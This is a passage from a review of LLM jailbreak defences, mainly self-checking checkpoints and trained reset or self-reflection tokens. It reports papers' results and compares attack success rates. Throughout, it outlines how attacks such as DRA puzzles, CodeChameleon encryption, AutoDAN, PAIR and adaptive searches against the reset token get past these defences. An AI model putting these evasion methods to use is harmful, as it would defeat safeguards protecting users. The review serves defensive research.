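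Checking every 16 tokens instead of every 32 doubles the number of checks and, if each check rereads the draft from the beginning, nearly doubles the amount of text read. It also makes the earliest verdicts less reliable, because the first draft to be judged may consist of "Sure, here is". The extra checks also add to the risk of false alarms. However, a failed check wastes 16 tokens instead of 32.

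### Training a model to interrupt itself

The spacing of checks stops being a problem if the model can flag trouble at any token. Several groups have trained models to do this by adding a special token to the vocabulary that means "this is going wrong". The model already computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary at every step, so checking for this one requires no extra reading of the text. These methods change the weights, so they aren't self-critique at inference in the strict sense, and a developer has to repeat the training for each model. They do show what a model can achieve when it has been trained to recover from a bad start.

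In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) trained two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, to emit a reset token. When the token appears, the software discards everything before it and shows the user only what follows. The model can still see the discarded text while it writes the new answer, which may help it avoid the same mistake.

Each training example consists of a request, a safe answer and an unsafe answer. A safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, tests openings of the unsafe answer, cut at random points, until it finds one that is already unsafe. The aim is for the model to stop early, but not before there is anything to object to, which is the same compromise that governs the spacing of checkpoints. Training then minimises

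−log p(reset, safe answer | request, unsafe opening) − log p(safe answer | request)

The unsafe opening appears only as context, so the model learns to recover from it without learning to write it. A further stage trains on two kinds of preference pair. In the first, the preferred response is an unsafe opening followed by a reset and a safe answer, and the rejected response is the full unsafe answer. In the second, the preferred response is a safe answer, and the rejected response starts safely, resets and turns harmful.

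The models learned to reset mainly in the preference stage. Llama reset on 0.2% of harmful requests after the first stage and 49.9% after the preference stage, while Gemma went from 2.4% to 60.6%. Zhang and colleagues also tested the models on 1,033 harmful requests without any attack. The Llama trained to reset gave unsafe answers to 1.5% of them, compared with 5.2% for a Llama trained on the same data without resets. For Gemma the figures were 6.1% and 10.8%. Llama Guard 2 both selected the training examples and graded the answers, so some of the improvement may come from learning to avoid what that classifier flags.

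The advantage of resetting was larger with sampling than with greedy decoding. The ordinary Llama gave unsafe answers to 14.4% of requests, and the resetting one to 2.8%. When a request counted as a failure if any of ten sampled answers was unsafe, the rates were 66% and 16%. Resets therefore slow down a user who keeps asking, but the user can still get an unsafe answer.

The operator of such a model adjusts a continuous setting instead of N. Before the model chooses each token, the software can add a negative constant, called a logit bias, to the score of the reset token, which makes resets rarer. The Llama model with a reset token used it on half of the harmful requests, although the ordinary Llama gave unsafe answers to far fewer of them. Zhang and colleagues take such high rates as a sign that the models sometimes reset after a safe opening. On the harmful requests, the user waited an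 extra second on average for the first visible word, and the number of useful tokens per second fell by about 12%. A bias of −5 removed most of that slowdown and left safety at a similar level, but a bias of −20 doubled the share of unsafe answers. On tests unrelated to safety, the models almost never reset.

### Attackers who know about the reset

Zhang and colleagues also attacked their own defence. They assumed an attacker who has the model's weights and knows about the reset token, but who can neither type it into the prompt nor alter its probability directly. The attack searches for a string of characters to append to the request. It looks for a string that makes a chosen harmful opening likely and, at every position in that opening, keeps the probability of a reset below about 0.7%. If the model produces the opening and resets later anyway, the attack takes the longer text as its new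 target and continues, for up to an hour of computation per request. The table gives attack success rates for this search and for three standard attacks, first without and then with reset training:

| Attack | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilled opening | 50.4% → 11.6% | 85.0% → 2.6% |
| GCG (searches for a string to append) | 77.0% → 32.0% | 62.5% → 16.5% |
| AutoDAN (evolves readable role-play prompts) | 82.0% → 60.0% | 84.0% → 37.0% |
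| Search aimed at the reset token | 82.0% → 27.5% | 73.0% → 21.0% |

The attack designed to defeat the defence was much less effective than AutoDAN, which does not account for resets. This is a reason for caution about the 21.0% and 27.5%, because an attacker who combined AutoDAN's prompts with knowledge of the reset token might well do better than either attack. Zhang and colleagues describe all the models they tested as far from adequately robust.

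Zhang and colleagues allow one reset per answer because the text after a reset was almost always safe in their ordinary tests. This did not hold under AutoDAN, where Llama reset in 84.5% of cases, yet 37.0% of attacks succeeded. Even if every attack without a reset had succeeded, those would make up only 15.5% of all attacks, so at least 21.5% produced a harmful answer after a reset. The model detected the problem and then wrote something harmful again, much as Kim and colleagues' models did when the jailbreak was still in their context during the rewrite. A fixed refusal after each reset would have kept the success rate to at most 15.5%, without a second check.

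Huang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to reasoning models in *Self-Reflection Improves Safety of Large Reasoning Models*. As part of standard post-training, their models learn to emit a self-reflection token when their output turns harmful and to recover from there. Their score for harmful output (HCR) fell from 13.8% to 4.1%. They also designed an attack against their own mechanism, and report that the trained models were still considerably safer under it than the baseline, without having seen such attacks in training.

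### Going back only part of the way

A full reset suits an answer that should have been a refusal. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) points out that it is wasteful when a model has written several acceptable pages and one abusive phrase. Its method trains the model to return to any earlier point and replace only the offending part. Operators can switch this behaviour off for particular safety policies, or make it more or less frequent.

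Finer corrections are harder to teach. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) tested a model trained on data made by that recipe, and Gemini 2.0 judged its general answers significantly worse than those of a standard instruction-tuned model. Another drawback the paper reports is that the model has to use tokens to rewrite the problematic segment. In the paper's own design, the model emits one token naming the type of violation and another that triggers the step back.

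### Rewarding useful interruptions

*REFLECTOR* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) focuses on attacks whose harmful part appears late in the model's answer. One of these, DRA, hides the request in a puzzle in which the model has to pick out bracketed letters, assemble them into a question and answer it. The harmful content in such answers typically starts after the first 20 tokens, past the tokens that ordinary safety training affects most.

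In the first of their two training stages, the model answers 1,500 such attacks, and the software cuts each answer off at a random step. GPT-5, acting as a teacher, then writes a short passage criticising the text so far and another explaining what to do instead, and the model continues to a refusal. The model learns to imitate the whole sequence, with a marker token before the teacher's criticism. Unlike a reset, this leaves the harmful opening in place before the criticism, so a service that shows text as the model writes it would have to hide the opening.

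The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes eight answers to each request, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. On a harmful request, a safe final answer scores 1 and a harmful one 0. Ma and colleagues add 0.3 if the model interrupted itself and ended safely, and subtract 0.3 if it interrupted itself and still ended in harm. A refusal after a false start therefore scores 1.3, compared with 1 for a plain refusal. Answers to harmful requests still became shorter in this stage, falling from an average of 392 tokens to 303, close to the original model's 296, even though the bonus might seem to encourage pointless false starts.

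The DRA attack succeeded against the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in 90.0% of cases and against the trained version in 7.7%. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the rate fell from 91.4% to 9.6%. Instructing the original Llama to reflect on safety as it reasoned reduced the rate only to 85.0%. Ma and colleagues infer that a model can ignore an external instruction or follow it only superficially. This criticism applies less to Progressive Self-Reflection, which they group with such prompts, because there the software takes the verdict from the probabilities and acts on it whether or not the model would have. Ma and colleagues didn't test the two methods against each other.

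The defence also worked against attacks absent from training. When Ma and colleagues replaced DRA in training with any one of three other indirect attacks, DRA succeeded less than 10% of the time. The success rate of an attack that shifts the topic gradually over several turns fell from 79% to 9%. Filling the prompt with 16 examples of harmful compliance still worked 28% of the time. Scores on school mathematics rose from 84.5% to 90.2%.

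It is less clear how much of this is due to the reward for interruptions. With that reward set to zero, the DRA attack succeeded in 16.4% of cases, which suggests that the reward matters. But three of the five scores reported for that setting are the same as those of the model before any reinforcement learning, so the comparison may not be a valid test of the reward's effect.

To test the defence against an adversary who knows the mechanism, Ma and colleagues blocked the model from emitting the marker token. The success rate of DRA rose only from 7.7% to 9.2%. They conclude that the model has internalised the correction and doesn't depend on the marker. The result also fits a simpler explanation, that training taught the model to refuse these puzzles near the start, so there was no interruption to suppress. A harder test would be a search, like that of Zhang and colleagues, for prompts that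 keep the model from changing course once it has begun to comply.

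## What a model recognises as harmful in its own text

A checkpoint depends on the model flagging text that it has just written. This can work because continuing a text and judging it are different tasks. A compliant opening makes further compliance likely, but the checkpoint puts the draft inside a sentence that the model completes with "harmless" or "harmful", and neither word would continue the draft itself. An attacker's instruction to begin with "Sure" should also have little effect on which of the two words is more likely.

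### How accurate the verdict is

Phute, Helbling and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Self Defense*, made some of the earliest measurements. They collected 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers from each of two models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B, and had both models judge all of them. The critic saw only the answer, without the request behind it. The question about harm came either before the answer or after it:

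| Critic | Author of the text | Question first: harmful text caught / false alarms | Question last: harmful text caught / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 96% / 0% | 98% / 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| Llama 2 | Llama 2 | 96% / 42% | 98% / 9% |
| Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | 100% / 80% | 100% / 38% |

Both models caught nearly all the harmful text, including their own, and differed mainly in false alarms. When the question came first, Llama 2 flagged even an answer about how to open a spreadsheet as harmful. Progressive Self-Reflection falls between the two arrangements, because the words "harmless or harmful" come before the draft in its sentence and the verdict comes after.

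The detection rates probably overstate how well the critics detect harm. Phute and colleagues hand-picked explicitly harmful answers for Llama 2, so the test contained few hard cases. With only 50 harmful answers per model, one miss is also compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 10%.

### Recognising harm and refusing

Later work looked inside models to see whether judging harm and refusing are separate processes. At every token, each layer of a model produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Researchers can find a direction that corresponds to harmfulness by subtracting one average from another:

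harmfulness direction = mean hidden state over harmful requests − mean hidden state over harmless requests

Steering means adding this difference to the hidden states while the model runs. If steering changes the model's behaviour in the expected way, the direction influences that behaviour as well as correlating with harm.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) computed this direction at the last token of the user's request, for Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. They computed a refusal direction a few tokens later, after the markers that close the user's turn, by subtracting the average for accepted requests from the average for refused ones. Steering along either direction made the models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone couldn't show whether the two directions differed.

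They therefore added a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm, and had the model answer "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request the right answer is "No", which is also a word typical of refusals. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". Steering can therefore push a model towards refusing without changing its judgement about harm. Even without steering, a model can also accept a request that it internally represents as harmful. Many of the harmful requests that Llama 2 accepted had hidden states closer to those of harmful requests than to those of harmless ones.

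That experiment concerns requests, whereas a checkpoint judges the model's own draft. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, extended the analysis to the answer, using Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, both instruction-tuned. They computed new directions from hidden states averaged over the first 32 tokens of harmful, harmless and refusing answers, which happens to be the length of draft at Phan and colleagues' first checkpoint. They then examined three attacks that had succeeded:

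- DAN, which gives the model a persona, left the harm signal in place when the model read the request but suppressed the refusal signal.
- PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting the request, suppressed the harm signal.
- CodeAttack, which hides the request in computer code, suppressed both.

Once the model began writing, the harm signal under the DAN and PAIR jailbreaks was about as strong as in ordinary harmful answers. Under CodeAttack it was weaker, but still distinct from the signal in harmless answers. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognises harmful content while generating it but still doesn't refuse. The same directions appeared in five model families.

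This is good evidence that a checkpoint has something to detect, but weaker evidence that the model has reached a judgement, since a direction that separates harmful answers from harmless ones may partly track their topic or vocabulary. It also does not show whether the judging prompt works by relieving the pressure to comply. A direct test would be to have the model judge the same drafts with and without the attacker's request in its context, and compare the errors.

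### The harm probabilities and their overlap

Phan and colleagues examined the verdict itself. At a checkpoint they computed

normalised harm probability = p("harmful") / (p("harmless") + p("harmful"))

and plotted its distribution for several collections of prompts. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the values separated harmful from harmless content sharply. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has had no extensive safety training, separated them less cleanly but still reasonably well. Some ability to label harm therefore seems to come from ordinary training text.

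Where the score distributions for harmful and harmless text overlap, the critic makes mistakes, and moving the threshold trades misses for false alarms. Only a better critic or a better question reduces both. Extra checks don't remove the overlap. If the model gives a harmful passage a score of 0.2 because it doesn't associate the topic with harm, a later check will probably miss it too, unless the text generated between the checks makes the harm more obvious.

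The plots don't give error rates, because they group drafts by the source of the prompt and not by whether the draft was harmful. This matters most for the instruction-tuned models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave harmful answers to 0.83% of AdvBench requests without any defence, so nearly all its AdvBench drafts should score close to zero. Somebody would have to label the drafts as harmful or harmless to estimate misses and false alarms.

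The base model's results suggest that its critic works better on some sets of harmful requests than on others. When the model kept checking until the end of its answer, the share of harmful outputs fell from 89.4% to 5.5% on HEx-PHI, but only from 96.2% to 16.2% on AdvBench and from 92.3% to 24.0% on MaliciousInstructions.

### Whether self-correction is superficial

At a checkpoint, the model gives a direct verdict on its own text. In a revision round without a separate checkpoint, the evidence that the model noticed a problem is usually that its second answer is better. Researchers disagree about what that improvement means.

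Liu, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality*, argue that intrinsic self-correction is superficial. They gave Mistral 7B, an open model without safety training, general instructions to avoid toxicity or stereotypes, and repeated them for up to ten rounds. To measure what changed inside the model, they trained a simple toxicity classifier and computed the similarity between its weights and the hidden states in each layer, on a scale from 0 to 2 where lower is less toxic. In the later layers, the best value with self-correction was about 0.98 and the worst without it was about 1.03.

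Liu and colleagues also looked separately at two parts of each layer: attention heads, which relate tokens to one another, and feed-forward layers, which many researchers regard as a store of knowledge. On multiple-choice questions about social bias, the instruction made the attention heads less biased over successive rounds, but the feed-forward layers became more biased than they were without it. They infer that the instruction gives the model a shortcut to a better answer but leaves the immoral associations in place.

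Their reading of the answers supports this. In 87% of 300 sampled cases, the model mostly added milder text to its earlier answer and often repeated the toxic phrase. One answer reported that a footballer had been suspended for calling her opponents "a bunch of cowards". When told to correct itself, the model kept the insult and added that she had apologised. This example is mild because the insult is reported speech, but the pattern resembles Chacón Menke and Tan's observation that Llama-3.1 kept harmful content and added warnings.

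The hidden-state evidence is harder to interpret because hidden states have thousands of dimensions, in which most pairs of directions are almost unrelated, so a change of 0.05 could be trivial or substantial. These small changes clearly carried information, though. In the same study, their pattern across layers predicted whether one instruction would correct an answer that another had got wrong, with 88% to 98% accuracy depending on the type of bias.

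Lee, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Intrinsic Moral Self-Correction with Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured the change against controls. They tested six open models of 2.6 to 7 billion parameters, from the Zephyr, Qwen2.5, Mistral and LFM2 families. For each instruction to revise, they computed

shift = mean hidden state over the revised answer − mean hidden state over the first answer

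and compared it with a steering vector, the difference between the average hidden states for non-toxic and toxic text. The shift pointed towards the non-toxic side when the instruction asked for a respectful answer and towards the toxic side when it asked for an offensive one. Random directions had a similarity of about 0.001, and an instruction to be more concise produced a weaker match than the moral instructions did. The match persisted when the steering vectors came from a different collection of texts.

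Lee and colleagues then added the average shift to the hidden states of models that had received no instruction to revise. In all six models, this reduced toxicity on toxic prompts more than the instruction did. The comparison is biased towards the shift, because they report its strongest effect over a range of layers and strengths. The shift still has a causal effect, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the internal change is negligible.

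The two findings can both hold, because a small shift in the hidden states, in the right direction, can change which words come next without erasing what the model has learned about stereotypes. Neither experiment shows that the model found the fault in its first answer. The models became more toxic on request as readily as they became less toxic, which suggests that the shift reflects following an instruction about style. The shift is also measured between two different texts, and a politer text would probably produce a similar shift however it was written.

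Liu, Mao and colleagues (2024) offer a third account in a companion study, *On the Intrinsic Self-Correction Capability of LLMs*. They propose that the instruction activates a moral "concept" that makes the model less uncertain. They worked mainly with an instruction-tuned model built on Mistral 7B. For free text, they measured uncertainty by how much the meaning of an answer varies, and found that uncertainty generally fell as they repeated the instruction. But a model can also grow more certain of an answer that still contains the harmful part.

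Tests of a defence should check whether the harmful content is gone, as well as whether the score has improved. The dispute matters less for checkpoints, because the software deletes flagged text whatever happens to the hidden states.

### Disguised requests

A model can only flag harmful text that it recognises as harmful. Phan and colleagues name this as a limitation, and their results vary greatly between attacks. The table gives attack success rates without checks and with checks that continue until the end of the answer. CodeChameleon encrypts the request and presents it as a programming task that includes the decryption routine, and the language-game attack hides the request in a game.

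| Attack | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 72.9% → 0.0% | 27.0% → 1.0% |
| PAIR | 28.6% → 18.4% | 36.7% → 20.4% |
| CodeChameleon | 96.4% → 60.5% | 93.3% → 30.2% |
| Language game | 88.6% → 46.2% | 95.8% → 84.8% |

AutoDAN's role-play prompts lead to answers in plain language, and the checks stopped almost all of them. But the checks removed only about one in nine of the successful language-game attacks on Qwen. The CodeChameleon results fit the weak harm signal that Chua and colleagues found under CodeAttack.

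The results for PAIR are more puzzling. In the same two models, Chua and colleagues found a strong harm signal in answers to successful PAIR attacks, yet more than half of these attacks got past the checks. When a model labels an answer "harmless" or "harmful", it may not use all the information in its hidden states. Or PAIR's rewriting may soften the request, making some of the answers only borderline harmful.

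Persuasive wording can also affect the internal signal. Zhao and colleagues used the hidden state at the end of the request as a detector, and it caught only 41.6% of successful persuasion attacks on Llama 2, 65.0% on Llama 3 and 75.0% on Qwen2. Such wording could also mislead a critic that sees the request.

Asking what a text is meant to achieve can help when the harm is spread over several parts. *SelfDefend* (2024) compared two detectors that read the user's request, one trained to point out a harmful passage and the other to summarise the request's intent. In one example, the DrAttack attack had split a harmful request into fragments. The passage detector missed it because no continuous stretch was harmful, but the intent detector caught it. At a checkpoint, a model could similarly summarise what its draft would help someone do, although it would have to write this summary at each check.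 A single example is also weak evidence of how often this works.

### Requests whose harm is unclear

Some apparent misses are disagreements about what counts as harm. Phan and colleagues looked at requests from a malicious-instructions test set that still got an answer after several checks. One asked how to use tax shelters to reduce taxable income, and Qwen recommended retirement accounts. Another asked for ways to use marijuana edibles, and the answer suggested brownies and cookies. GPT-4o gave similar answers to both.

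Using a retirement account to lower a tax bill is legal, and the law on cannabis depends on where the user lives. If the benchmark counts answers on these topics as violations, a critic could bring the measured violation rate to zero only by refusing ordinary questions about tax. An operator who wants a stricter or looser policy would have to state it in the judging prompt, because the word "harmful" alone leaves the model to decide these cases.

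Harmless requests can also look dangerous. XSTest is a set of such prompts, and Zhao and colleagues give the example of asking how to "kill the lights" in a room. Among XSTest requests that the models had wrongly refused, the hidden-state detector classified 100% as harmless for Llama 2, 78.5% for Llama 3 and 91.6% for Qwen2. A model's internal judgement may therefore be less prone to false alarms than its refusals. Its answer to a judging prompt may not have the same advantage, as Llama 2's verdict on the spreadsheet instructions suggests.

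### How false alarms accumulate

A critic with a low false-alarm rate can still interrupt many harmless answers if it runs often. If each check wrongly flags harmless text with probability f, independently of the others, then over n checks

share of harmless answers flagged at least once = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If each check wrongly flags harmless text 1% of the time (f = 1%) and the checks are independent, the 16 checks that fit into a 512-token answer would flag about 15% of harmless answers, and the 32 that fit into 1,024 tokens would flag about 28%. To keep the total below 1% over 16 checks, each check could wrongly flag harmless text only about once in 1,600 times. At Llama 2's 9% rate on its own text, 16 checks would flag 78% of harmless answers.

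Real errors are correlated, so the true figure for 16 checks should lie between 1% and 15%. It would be 1% if the errors coincided completely, because every check would flag the same 1% of answers. False alarms still do harm when they are correlated, because they are concentrated on particular subjects. The checks might interrupt a few users every time while most users never notice them.

Suppose one in a thousand answers on ordinary traffic is harmful, and the checks catch it. If they also flag 15% of harmless answers, they will interrupt about 150 harmless answers for each harmful one.

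### Scores on ordinary tasks

Phan and colleagues measured the effect on four ordinary tasks. SAMSum asks for summaries of chats and scores their word overlap with a reference summary. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, GPQA graduate-level science questions, and MMLU multiple-choice questions on many subjects. The scores without checks and with checks until the end of the answer were:

| Model | SAMSum | GSM8K | GPQA | MMLU |
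|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 31.5 → 31.7 | 79.8 → 80.7 | 28.0 → 28.1 | 60.8 → 61.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 26.3 → 26.3 | 58.8 → 57.2 | 20.2 → 20.3 | 27.8 → 27.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 35.7 → 35.6 | 93.0 → 93.0 | 33.6 → 33.6 | 62.9 → 63.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 33.7 → 33.0 | 90.3 → 90.5 | 38.6 → 38.6 | 71.9 → 72.0 |

The changes are small and go in both directions, and Phan and colleagues attribute them to randomness. If false alarms had replaced 15% of the 14-billion-parameter model's mathematics answers with refusals, its score would have fallen from 93% to about 79%. So on this kind of text, either false alarms must be much rarer than in the example of 16 independent errors, or the model must usually recover from them.

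We can learn little about borderline requests from these tasks, because a sum about apples or a summary of a chat about dinner contains almost nothing resembling harm. The normalised harm probability of such text should be far below the threshold, while false alarms are most likely near the threshold. Short answers also pass few checkpoints, so errors have little chance to accumulate.

Other evaluations separately measure how a defence affects responses to harmless prompts. *Defending Jailbreak Prompts via In-Context Adversarial Game* (2024) reports MMLU accuracy and the share of XSTest prompts that a defended model wrongly rejects. *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain* (2024) sets a classifier's threshold low enough to stop every jailbreak in its test, then counts refusals on AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions. It treats the defence as having failed if it refuses more than 5% of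 these instructions.

Progressive Self-Reflection would suit either test because its harm probability can be used as an adjustable score. Greedy decoding would also make false alarms easy to count on XSTest. An answer that no check flags should be the same with and without the defence, so a changed answer probably means a false alarm, even if the rewritten answer leaves the average score unchanged.

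## How the benefit changes as rounds are added

Each later checkpoint covers new text, while another revision round goes over the same answer again. Further rounds can therefore stop helping for different reasons in the two cases, so the results need to be considered separately.

### Most of the change from revision comes in the first round

In the Constitutional AI experiments, a preference model scored each first answer and four successive rewrites for harmlessness. The average score rose with every rewrite, but the developers warned that such scores become less reliable at high values, such as those of the later rewrites. In the samples they read, the first rewrite almost always removed most of the harm, and the benefit of later ones was less obvious. Helpfulness, scored separately, fell with successive rewrites.

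Kim and colleagues ran their loop for up to ten rounds. The attack success rates, by the cost model's scores, were:

| Rounds allowed | Starling-LM-7B-alpha | Zephyr-7B-beta | Zephyr-7B-beta, exchange shown as JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.1% | 79.7% | 79.7% |
| 1 | 2.0% | 5.3% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 2.9% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 2.1% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| 6 | 0.4% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
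| 10 | 0.4% | 1.4% | 0.1% |

The paper places the plateau after the fourth round. This fits Zephyr, which improved by only another half a percentage point by round ten, or about 13 of its 2,623 answers. Starling had almost stopped improving after the second round. The first round accounts for about 98% of the total improvement on Starling and 95% on Zephyr.

Later rounds help less both because few harmful answers are left and because those few are harder to fix. Only 6.6% of Zephyr's first rewrites failed, but about 55% of its second rewrites and about 90% of its fourth rewrites did. If second rewrites had failed at the same rate as first rewrites, 0.35% of attacks would have succeeded after two rounds, compared with the 2.9% that Kim and colleagues measured.

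The loop may have stopped producing new text after round five. Starling's average harm score is the same to three decimal places from round five to round ten. Because the software drew tokens at random, new rewrites of the 11 or so remaining answers would almost certainly have changed that average slightly. Either the model kept returning the same answers word for word, or the software had stopped rewriting them. In both cases, more rounds with the same instruction would be useless, though a different instruction might still work.

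The pattern is similar without a gate. Lee and colleagues had six small open models complete 500 sentence openings likely to lead to toxic text, then told each model four times to make its completion respectful and non-toxic. Two classifiers scored the completions from 0 to 1, and the averages were:

| Model | First answer | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2-2.6B-Exp | 0.633 | 0.364 | 0.330 | 0.320 | 0.311 |
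| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 0.650 | 0.244 | 0.231 | 0.225 | 0.218 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.573 | 0.191 | 0.167 | 0.156 | 0.154 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 0.268 | 0.072 | 0.059 | 0.049 | 0.046 |
| Zephyr-7B-alpha | 0.222 | 0.062 | 0.059 | 0.057 | 0.047 |
| Zephyr-7B-beta | 0.238 | 0.105 | 0.088 | 0.079 | 0.078 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that almost the entire effect comes in the first round. By these figures, that round accounts for between 83% and 94% of the improvement over four rounds, depending on the model. Average toxicity kept falling after that, but it was levelling off well above zero. After four rounds, LFM2 still had about half of its original toxicity, and the two Qwen models had about a third and a quarter of theirs. Unlike an attack success rate, an average toxicity score falls if every completion becomes slightly milder, even if none becomes acceptable.

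These are old or small models, but newer and larger ones show a similar pattern in another field. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) had seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, repair their own programs for up to four rounds. On one standard set of programming problems, the first repair brought the largest gain for every model, between 2.4 and 9.8 percentage points. The second still helped, but the fourth brought no gain for three models. It is much easier to tell that a program fails than that a sentence is harmful, so the levelling off doesn't depend on the vagueness of "harm".

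### Six rounds for detoxification, one for jailbreaks

Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, report that performance levelled off more slowly. They repeated general instructions to a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model and looked for the round after which its performance stopped changing significantly. For toxic sentence openings this took about six rounds on average, while performance on a jailbreak-defence task peaked in the first round and stayed at that level.

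The six rounds are compatible with the results of Lee and colleagues, because toxicity can make nine tenths of its total fall in one round and still decline slightly over several more. The two studies also count rounds differently. Liu and colleagues included their first instruction in the original request for a non-toxic completion, so their first round contains no rewriting and their sixth is the fifth rewrite. In later rounds they asked for a completion "less toxic than the last sentence", which always leaves room for a further reduction, whereas Lee and colleagues asked for text that was simply non-toxic. That difference in wording could by itself make the decline last for more rounds.

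In the jailbreak task, asking the model for the same verdict again didn't improve it. The model first responds to a harmful or harmless prompt. The software then asks whether the response describes harmful behaviour, and the model chooses (a) for yes or (b) for no. In each later round, the software tells the model to review its choice and keep it if confident. The task measures judgement, as a checkpoint does, and the model never rewrites anything, so the result isn't evidence that one rewrite is enough.

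The result still suggests that an operator gains little by asking the same critic the same question about the same text several times, but it provides no estimate of how many rewrites a harmful answer needs. Liu and colleagues say multiple-choice tasks converge faster because they are simpler than free writing. This is plausible, since a model with two options has few ways to improve gradually. The instruction to keep a confident answer also discourages change.

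### Activated concepts and falling uncertainty

Why should repeated instructions lead to a stable answer at all? Liu and colleagues build on their earlier proposal that instructions activate a moral "concept". They treat the answer as a mixture of what the model would write under a moral concept and under an immoral one:

p(answer | conversation) = p(answer | moral, conversation) · p(moral | conversation) + p(answer | immoral, conversation) · p(immoral | conversation)

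If each instruction makes the moral concept more probable, the second term shrinks and the answers increasingly come from one source instead of a mixture of two. Uncertainty then falls, and once the answers hardly vary in meaning, another round changes little.

As in their earlier work, they tracked the concept by comparing hidden states with a toxicity classifier. The similarity levelled off after several rounds. Uncertainty also fell, but took about ten rounds to reach its lowest level, several rounds after performance had stabilised. They infer that a moderate level of uncertainty is low enough to stabilise the output.

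The researchers also tested whether changes in the concept predict changes in uncertainty. For each of 2,000 sentence openings, they picked two rounds at random and recorded how the hidden states differed between them. They trained a simple classifier on 1,600 of these cases, and it predicted whether uncertainty had risen or fallen in the other 400 with an average accuracy of 83.18%.

Liu and colleagues describe the relation as strongly causal, but a prediction of this kind can't establish that. Both quantities change over the rounds, so the classifier may have partly learned to recognise which round came later. The accuracy is also hard to judge without knowing how often uncertainty fell. If it fell in 80% of the pairs, a classifier that always predicted a fall would be right 80% of the time.

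A simpler explanation could account for at least some of the convergence. The software keeps every earlier instruction and answer in the conversation, so by round eight the model reads seven similar answers before writing another. Language models tend to continue patterns in their context, so an eighth similar answer is likely whether or not any moral concept is active. Running the same rounds with only the latest answer in the context would help separate the two explanations.

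Their two interventions give more direct evidence about cause. In one, every instruction was to make the completion more toxic, and the hidden states moved further towards toxicity than they had without any instruction. In the other, rounds 2, 5 and 8 used this toxic instruction and the rest used the ordinary moral one. The hidden states immediately became much more toxic in those three rounds, even after several moral instructions.

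So the instruction controls the internal signal, as Lee and colleagues also found when they added the shift to the hidden states directly. Liu and colleagues call the activated concept irreversible, but they appear to mean only that it stays moral as long as all the instructions are moral. In the second intervention, a single hostile instruction overrode the earlier rounds, so those rounds had built up no lasting resistance. If the jailbreak stays in the model's context during a revision loop, the fifth rewrite may be as exposed to the attacker's instruction as the first.

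### Why revision can level off above zero

Levelling off doesn't have to mean that some answers are beyond repair. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derive a formula for repeated correction from two probabilities. They state it for the accuracy of answers, but it can equally describe the share of harmful ones. Let s be the probability that a safe answer is still safe after a round, and r the probability that a round repairs a harmful one. If h is the share of harmful answers, then

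h after a round = h before it · (1 − r) + (1 − h before it) · (1 − s)

The first part is harm that the round failed to fix, and the second is harm that it introduced. Applying the same step t times gives

h after t rounds = H + (s − r)ᵗ · (h at the start − H), where H = (1 − s) / (1 − s + r)

The gap between the share of harmful answers and the floor H shrinks by the same factor each round. For example, if 80% of first answers are harmful, and each round repairs 70% of harmful answers and spoils 2% of safe ones, the harmful share falls to 24.4% after one round, 8.8% after two and 4.5% after three, and further rounds bring it closer to a floor of 2.8%. The floor exists because the rounds eventually spoil safe answers as fast as they repair harmful ones, even though every harmful answer in this example can be repaired.

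Yang and colleagues tested the formula on eight models, including Llama3-8B and GPT-4 Turbo. The tasks covered mathematics, programming and question answering, and none involved harmful requests. They estimated the two probabilities from a single round and found that the predicted curve closely matched the accuracy they measured over five rounds. When they changed the initial accuracy, accuracy still converged to the same value, as the formula predicts.

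If the gate never changes a safe answer, s equals 1 and there is no floor, so the share of harmful answers should fall towards zero by the same factor each round. Kim and colleagues' loop meets this condition exactly, because it uses the same model for the gate and for grading the results. Yet Zephyr's share of harmful answers fell by a factor of 15 in the first round and by a factor of less than 2 in the second, and it was still 1.4% after the tenth.

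The assumption that r remains constant fails here. Yang and colleagues derive the formula for a single question, where a fixed chance of repair is reasonable, and then apply it to a whole collection using averages. A collection of jailbreaks mixes attacks that almost any rewrite defeats with attacks that survive most rewrites. The easy attacks are defeated first, so the average chance of repair among the rest drops with each round. An operator who extrapolated from the first round would therefore greatly overestimate the benefit of the second.

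### Checkpoints level off on some attacks and not on others

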